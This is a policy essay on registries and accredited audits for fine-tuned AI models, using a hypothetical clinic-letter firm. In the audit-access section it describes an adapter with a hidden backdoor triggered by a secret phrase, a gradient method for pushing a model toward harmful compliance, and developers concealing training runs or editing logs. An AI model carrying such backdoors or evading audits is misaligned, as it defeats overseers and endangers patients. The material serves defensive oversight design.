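Suppose researchers discover that the clinic-letter firm's base model tends to leave out a patient's allergies when the case notes contain a certain abbreviation. The flaw affects only one release. Officials search a registry for every entry that lists this release as its parent and find 60 products. They then search for entries that list any of those 60 as a parent, find 25 more, and repeat the search until they find no more products.

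The products on the resulting list still need testing, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some of them. Officials send the abbreviation to each emergency contact. The clinic-letter firm runs 200 notes through its tool, confirms the problem and warns its clinics the same day.

Other products would be harder to find:

| Affected product | Would the search find it? |
|---|---|
| Tuned from the flawed release and registered | Yes |
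| Tuned from another adapter's unregistered model | Only if its entry also names the original base |
| Merged from several models | Only if the entry names all of them |
| Trained on answers that the flawed model wrote | Only if the entry names models that generated data |
| Switched to the flawed base since the last update | No |
| Built by a hospital for its own staff | Not if the registry covers only products on sale |
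| Released by someone who ignored the law | No |

Missing links add up along a chain. If each developer registers and correctly names its direct parent with probability q, independently of the others, a search finds a product k steps below the flawed model with probability

P = qᵏ

With q at 90%, the search finds 73% of products three steps down. With q at 40%, it finds about 6%. A q of 40% is plausible, since more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent, although some of those are originals that have none. If every entry also named the original base, which would take one extra line, the chance of finding a product would stay at roughly q however long the chain became, as long as each developer adapting a model knew its original base.

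### Testing the case for registries

The argument for registries starts from the premise that regulators cannot oversee models they don't know about. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that officials knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. This is less true of the largest developers now, because the European Commission can demand information from them and California requires them to publish reports. The premise is more convincing for companies that adapt existing models, because a regulator cannot send a demand to a company it has never heard of. New York's list will cover the wrong companies, since its officials could probably have named them already.

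Officials also need time to act on what they see. New York did not announce the first full-time employee of its AI oversight office until September 2026, Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

A second premise is that someone must be able to trace incidents to their source. McKernon and colleagues compare AI models with medical devices, which carry identifiers that let US officials follow them from the factory to the patient. The comparison is fair for products that companies sell under a stable name, but weaker for files that anyone can copy and alter. A developer could publish a warning about its base model without a registry, but a registry would let officials contact people who adapted the model and missed the warning, and check who has responded.

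Finally, supporters assume registration is quick and inexpensive. The short entry above would take the clinic-letter firm perhaps an hour, because it already knows every fact in it. The full entry that McKernon and colleagues propose is more demanding, with sections on security, test results and monitoring after release, but they intended it for the largest developers, which have the resources for it. New York also makes the companies on its list pay the cost of running the scheme. A registry of small adapters would have to waive this charge or keep it very low.

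Registry entries cost money to check, even if they are cheap to file. One official spending half an hour on each of the 3,471 models without refusals that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face would need about a year of full-time work. Software would have to do most of the checking, while people looked at entries that were inconsistent or had led to complaints.

### Objections

The most practical objection to mandatory registries is the number of models they would have to cover. At the rate 10a Labs measured in early 2026, about 338 a month, Hugging Face would have about 6,500 models without refusals by now, not counting compressed copies. Developers publish these models more than eight times as fast as companies complete filings in China, and such models are only a small part of what Hugging Face hosts.

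McKernon and colleagues want to keep "thousands of low-risk AI models" out of the registry for this reason. The figures rule out having officials read each entry before a model's release, but they are less of a problem for a registry that software fills in and officials search only when something goes wrong.

Critics can also point out that malicious adapters will not register. This is true, and no penalty will change it for someone who uploads a model from an anonymous account. Hadfield and colleagues reply that a registry exposes such people, because failure to register marks them out for scrutiny. Their reply depends on how many honest developers comply. Imagine 10,000 legitimate products and 100 malicious ones, none of which register:

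| Legitimate products that register | Unregistered products | Share of unregistered products that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,100 | 2% |
| 90% | 1,100 | 9% |
| 99% | 200 | 50% |

At 50% compliance, an unregistered product almost certainly comes from someone who forgot the rule or never heard of it. A missing registration becomes a useful warning sign only when nearly everyone complies, which is plausible for commercial software and very unlikely for hobbyists. Someone who modifies a model for malicious purposes could also register it with a bland description, and registration would then make it look respectable.

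A registry can be useful even if criminals ignore it, because many of the risks of fine-tuning come from people with no bad intentions. A firm that accidentally weakens its model's refusals, or inherits a flaw from its base model, has good reason to want a warning. But lawmakers should not justify a registry as a defence against criminals.

Entries also become outdated. China intended one of its registries to track updates, but ChinaTalk found that few developers refiled when they changed their models in 2022 and 2023. If a firm retrained its model every month, its entry would be up to six versions out of date under a twice-yearly update and up to 24 under a two-year renewal. Most of those versions would share the same base, so the entry would still work for tracing. Lawmakers could therefore require an immediate update when the base changes and let entries lapse if nobody confirms them.

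A list of valuable models might also attract thieves. McKernon and colleagues warn that a registry could reveal where a developer keeps its hardware, who has access to a model and which dangerous tasks it can perform. They would keep most of this confidential and publish only enough for buyers to check that a model is listed. Hacker and Holweg propose a repository that holds the models themselves, which would be far riskier because it would put several companies' closed models in one place. It would be better for each company to keep its own copy and deposit only the hash. A shared repository creates little extra risk for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

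The last objection is that registration may grow into licensing. McKernon and colleagues say they do not want a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, restricted access and compulsory off switches among the policies that a registry would make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step towards licensing where the public sees a need for it. Spangler reports that, months before New York's first registration deadline, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

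Opponents are therefore right that a registry makes licensing easier, but people who believe the most dangerous models should need permission will count that as an advantage. For small adapters, lawmakers could limit the risk that registration turns into licensing by passing a statute that requires the office to accept every complete entry and bars it from adding duties without new legislation.

### Narrower registries

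A registry could list only tuned versions of the most capable models, whoever made them. It would have few enough entries for officials to read each one. This would suit concerns about weapons and cyberattacks, but it would leave out the clinic-letter firm and almost all of the models without refusals. Someone would also have to keep the definition of "most capable" up to date. McKernon and colleagues set their thresholds just above the best models of early 2024 and expected to revise them continually.

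Another option is to list only commercial products. Officials can identify companies that sell software and fine those that don't register, and buyers can check the registry. Such a registry would have included the clinic-letter tool and Cursor's Composer 2, and Cursor's customers would have learned from the entry that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese base model. Leaving out hobbyists would spare them paperwork, but the registry would then miss most uncensored models.

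Hosting platforms could instead make entries automatically. A site such as Hugging Face already records which account uploaded a file and when, and it can compute a hash and run a lineage test if the uploader names no parent. A fine-tuning service also has a record of the base model, because it loaded that model itself. The registry would then include models from people who would never have filled in a form. But uploaders could move to a site in another country, and the registry would miss models that a firm tunes on its own machines and sells directly.

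| Design | Entries | Includes the clinic-letter tool? | Includes uncensored models on Hugging Face? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned versions of the most capable models | Few | No | Very few | Small models in sensitive uses |
| Commercial products | Moderate | Yes | Only those that someone sells | Free models |
| Automatic entries by platforms | Very many | Only if the firm used a fine-tuning service | Yes | Models tuned and sold privately |

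Commercial registration and automatic entries each cover most of what the other misses. The two lists should use the same identifiers, so that anyone who looks up a flawed model on Hugging Face can also find the companies that sell products built on it. Platforms should register free models, and sellers should register their own products. Hobbyists would then have no form to fill in, and the clinic-letter firm would have one short entry to keep up to date.

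## Accredited third-party audits and the access they need

Anyone who relies on a registry entry is trusting the developer who wrote it. An outside auditor can check the entry against the model, the training data and the developer's records. Accreditation means a recognised body has certified the auditor's competence and independence. Outsiders already examine some of the largest AI companies, mostly under voluntary agreements, but none of the main laws and proposals would require an audit of a typical developer that fine-tunes an existing model. Auditing every such developer would be expensive, so random audits and audits after complaints are more practical for small firms.

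### What an auditor would check

An auditor of a fine-tuned model would check whether the developer's report is true and complete, and whether it supports the developer's safety claims. For the clinic-letter firm, the work might look like this:

| Statement in the firm's report | How the auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| The base model is a particular release | Compute the hash of the firm's copy and compare the tuned weights with it |
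| The tuned model refuses 91% of 500 harmful requests | Run the same prompts again, then try unpublished ones |
| The data is about 26,000 letters, most of them from 12 clinics | Count the files and match them to the clinics' contracts |
| Software removed patients' names | Read a random sample of letters |
| Clinics are using version 1.0 | Compare the hash of the audited file with the one a clinic runs |
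| The tool is safe for drafting physician letters | Judge whether the tests cover errors that could hurt patients |

A report can be accurate and still mislead by leaving something out. If a firm trained five versions of a model and described only the one with the best refusal rate, the auditor would have to find the other four in the training logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem called portfolio blindness, in which an audit covers a company's best-behaved model and misses riskier ones, such as those fine-tuned for particular customers. The auditor therefore needs a list of every version the firm sells.

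Accurate figures may also fail to support the conclusion a company draws from them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The clinic-letter firm could make a similar mistake by citing its refusal rate as evidence that the tool gets doses right.

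### What each level of access can confirm

Much of the debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of leading closed models usually had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

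They distinguish black-box access from grey-box access, which reveals some internal signals, and white-box access, which covers the whole model. They use "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and deployed it. For a fine-tuned model, each kind of access can confirm different claims:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers | Refusal rates and task scores |
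| Some internal signals (grey-box) | See, for example, how likely the model was to choose each token | How close the model came to complying when it refused |
| Weights (white-box) | Search for failures mathematically, study the model's internal workings, fine-tune it further | The base model, which weights changed, how easily someone could remove the safeguards |
| Training data, code and logs (outside-the-box) | Read the examples and settings, trace each training run | Data sources, harmful examples, computation, number of runs |
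| Staff and internal documents (outside-the-box) | Interview people, read test results and records of decisions | Whether the firm followed its own procedures and what it knew before the sale |

An auditor can find problems by querying a model but cannot rule out others, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Suppose an adapter has harmful behaviour that is triggered by a secret phrase of three tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible phrases, so an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all.

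An auditor with the weights can search much more efficiently. One method alters the numbers inside the model that represent a prompt, instead of the prompt itself. If h stands for those numbers, the auditor moves them a small distance ε in the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely:

h′ = h + ε∇ₕ log P(harmful answer | h)

Auditors need access to a model's internals to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the model's activations to push it toward complying with a harmful request. If a very small change is enough to make the model comply, its refusals are fragile, even if it refused every prompt in the test. Casper and colleagues say that resisting such attacks is stronger evidence of safety than resisting ordinary prompts, though the methods are still developing. A search that uses the model's internals might still miss a secret phrase that triggers harmful behavior.

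The training data would probably reveal the phrase, since it would appear beside the harmful answers. But the auditor has to know that the developer has handed over all the data, and the training log provides a simple check:

examples × passes through the data = training steps × examples per step

Suppose the clinic-letter firm gives the auditor 26,000 letters and reports training on them once, but its log shows 1,000 steps of 32 letters each. That makes 32,000 letters, so the auditor should ask about the other 6,000. A dishonest firm could edit its own log, but a fine-tuning service has less reason to lie, so its log is better evidence.

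Reading a sample of the data is a poor way to find a few harmful examples. If ten of the 26,000 letters were harmful, an auditor who read 500 at random would have about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. The auditor should use software to screen every letter, then read the flagged letters and a random sample.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, which documents cannot, and they carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, so their argument is compatible with this one. For adapters, a sensible minimum is query access to both the base and tuned models, plus the training data and logs. The auditor would also need the weights if the report made claims about lineage or resistance to tampering.

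A firm that tuned an open-weight model on its own machines can provide all of this itself. A firm that used a fine-tuning service may not have the weights or the full log, so a law on auditor access should require the host, as well as the firm, to cooperate.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models:

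| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some internal signals, samples of logs and data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
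| 3: High | Several years | The whole model, all training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 paper describes the costs as very uncertain. It recommends the first audit level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When the paper was published, nobody could yet carry out the two highest levels, which depend partly on tools that can prove how a company used its processors.

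Even the cheapest of these audits would cost the clinic-letter firm more than 13,000 times as much as its $22 training run. But the levels are for companies with many models and thousands of staff, where deep access is expensive partly because there is so much to examine and protect. The firm has one model, 26,000 letters and a handful of employees, so an auditor could examine nearly everything in a few days.

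Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. A certificate for the firm's tool would list the version, the base model and the system prompt, and expire when the firm retrained the model. The auditor would then repeat the refusal test, but not the checks on unchanged data.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn from deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. Although METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an auditor of a fine-tuned model would face many of the same access problems.

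METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

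METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the test scores.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which a reader of the public report could not do. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought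 the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's judgement, which matters because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

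A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

An earlier METR review had worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a company did veto a review, readers would not learn that it existed.

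A disclosure law could improve on these arrangements by requiring that a regulator receive the full audit and letting the company redact only the public version. The auditor would state which findings depended on the redacted parts. For the clinic-letter firm, the public version could leave out the letters and the clinics' names and still report that the auditor had repeated the refusal test and got a similar result.

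### Accrediting the auditors

Two existing systems show how accreditation and public reporting could work. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies' procedures for managing AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be independently audited every year.

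| | ISO/IEC 42006 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How a company manages its AI work, under the related standard ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a platform meets its legal duties |
| Who approves the auditor | Usually a national accreditation body | Nobody in advance, but the law sets conditions |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The company |
| What the public sees | Usually only the certificate | The audit report, without confidential information |

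Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. If the audit is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations or justify not following them. These rules would suit audits of fine-tuned models. The ISO system also requires auditors to be approved in advance, but it audits procedures, and a company with good procedures can still sell a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. A fine-tuning rule could combine the two by requiring accredited auditors to test the model itself and publish their findings.

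Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, similar to the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend separate endorsements for specialties, which would suit fine-tuning because an auditor of medical software needs to understand privacy but not biological weapons. An accreditation body could test applicants by giving them models with known faults and counting how many faults they find.

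Auditors' independence is harder to test than their competence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding such shares and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, because many experts own shares in AI companies and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

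In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Auditors of frontier AI companies would find it difficult to stay below that limit because there are so few of these companies. It would be much easier for auditors of companies that fine-tune existing models, since an audit firm with 20 clients of equal size would get 5% of its fees from each.

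An accredited auditor should also be liable for careless work. If it certified the clinic-letter tool without running the tests, an injured patient or a clinic that relied on the certificate should be able to claim compensation from the auditor. But unlimited liability could lead auditors to turn away small clients who pay low fees. Lawmakers could cap liability for honest mistakes and leave it uncapped for fraud. Brundage and colleagues similarly want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. An auditor that leaked a client's secrets should be liable under its contract and could lose its accreditation.

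### Pledges and proposals for frontier companies

Current plans for outside audits concentrate on the largest developers. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. A developer that modifies someone else's model would be covered only if it signed the code and its changes were large enough to make it the provider of a systemic-risk model.

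In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced deadlines on December 3. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

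Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no set finish date. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract before anyone has examined a model. The auditors will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). New evaluators could start work quickly, but buyers would have no official way to tell good ones from bad ones. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a letter-drafting tool is very unlikely to pose one.

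*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier companies. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

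These plans could help adapters learn more about their base models, especially if auditors checked the original developer's tests of malicious fine-tuning. None of the plans would cover what an ordinary adapter then did to the model. The clinic-letter firm could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certifier would assess its management procedures and might never test the model.

### How New York City's audit rule fell short

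Requiring audits by law does not guarantee that many will appear. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use automated tools to help hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13.

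The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, think its tool falls outside the law, or be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so enforcement is difficult. An employer that expects an embarrassing result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

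A fine-tuning rule would have the same weakness if it required audits only for "substantial" modifications and let adapters decide what counted. Lawmakers could avoid this by using a measurable trigger, such as a ten-point fall in refusals, or by having the regulator choose whom to audit. An adapter that claimed an exemption could file a one-sentence explanation, so officials could at least count the claims and check some of them.

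### Arguments over compulsory audits

The main argument for making access compulsory is that companies otherwise decide what auditors see. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and depended on companies' goodwill for anything more. Anthropic has since given METR much more access, but it could change those terms. A company that adapts another developer's model has even less reason to invite an auditor, because few of its customers would think to ask for an audit.

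Opponents can object that auditors are scarce and expensive, but the seriousness of both problems depends on how deep the audits go. Suppose 2,000 companies sell fine-tuned models. Auditing each at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels would cost at least $600 million a year, which is far too much. A small audit might take one person four days and cost $5,000. Auditing all 2,000 would then cost $10 million a year and occupy about 36 people full-time. That is feasible, but $5,000 is still a lot for a firm with a few employees, especially if most audits find nothing wrong.

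Leaks are a more serious concern, because an auditor with several clients collects secrets from all of them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses.

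Auditors can avoid much of this risk by leaving confidential material with the developer. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the developer's servers, so that they can study the weights without copying them. For more sensitive work, auditors can visit the developer's offices, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other. Remote testing is not yet a complete solution, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights from some of the information the tests provide.

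Patients' letters need similar care. The auditor could read them on the clinic-letter firm's own computer and leave with only counts, such as the number of letters that still contained a name. Lawmakers would also have to state that auditors may see such records, because the firm's contracts with its clinics might otherwise forbid it.

Capture is the objection with the most support from other industries. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client, and Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems. They do not think banning fees that depend on the result is enough, because the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. A regulator could collect a fee from every seller and assign auditors itself, so that sellers could neither shop for a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.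 The Digital Services Act sets conditions on auditors' independence but still lets platforms choose their auditors.

Audits could also create false confidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. An auditor who approved such claims would add little except the appearance of rigour. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the investigators are competent.

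This is a strong argument against certifying a frontier model as "safe". It is weaker against audits of fine-tuning reports, because an auditor can verify a hash, a count of letters or a refusal rate. A certificate should therefore list the claims the auditor checked and the access the auditor had, and should not describe the model as safe. Cotra's point about evidence still applies. If the clinic-letter firm's auditor published its error counts and described its method, another auditor could notice a weak test.

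### Universal, random and complaint-driven audits

A regulator does not have to audit everyone to discourage false reports. Suppose a company saves an amount G by filing a false report. If the chance of an audit is p, the chance that the auditor detects the falsehood is d, and the fine is F, lying does not pay on average when

p × d × F > G

If a false report saves a company $5,000 and auditors detect 80% of the false reports they examine, a fine just above $6,250 is enough to deter false reporting when the regulator audits every company. If it audits 5% at random, the fine has to exceed $125,000. The main weakness of random audits of small firms is that a fine this large could bankrupt a company over an honest mistake. The regulator could reserve the fine for deliberate falsehoods and require companies that made honest mistakes to correct their reports and pay for a second audit.

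Complaints direct auditors only to problems that somebody has noticed. A doctor who saw wrong doses in several letters could report the clinic-letter tool, and the regulator could send an auditor within days. But the clinics would probably never send the tool harmful requests, so they would not notice that it had stopped refusing them. Patients would be just as unlikely to discover that the firm had falsely described its training data.

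| | Audit every seller | Audit 5% at random | Audit after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits a year, with 2,000 sellers | 2,000 | 100 | Depends on the complaints |
| Yearly cost at $5,000 each | $10 million | $500,000 | Depends on the complaints |
| Faults it finds best | Any that auditors can detect | Hidden faults, in the few sellers chosen | Faults that users notice |
| Does it show how common false reports are? | Yes | Yes, approximately | No |

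Random audits also measure how well the whole system works. If auditors found false statements in 8 of 100 reports chosen at random, the true rate among all sellers would probably be between 4% and 15%. They could not estimate that rate from 100 reports chosen because of complaints, even if 40 contained false statements. A regulator that knew the overall rate could do more audits when it rose and fewer when it fell.

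Universal audits make sense for the few companies with the most capable models. Those companies can pay for them, and a single undetected failure could affect millions of people or, with an open-weight model, be impossible to reverse. For companies that sell models they have adapted, the regulator could combine random audits, drawn from a registry, with complaints. The random audits would cost each of the 2,000 sellers $250 a year if split equally.

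Competitors might file complaints to burden each other, so the regulator should ask for evidence, such as the prompt and the answer that caused concern. An official could try the same prompt before sending an auditor. Neither method would reach anonymous uploaders, but anyone can download and test their models without permission.
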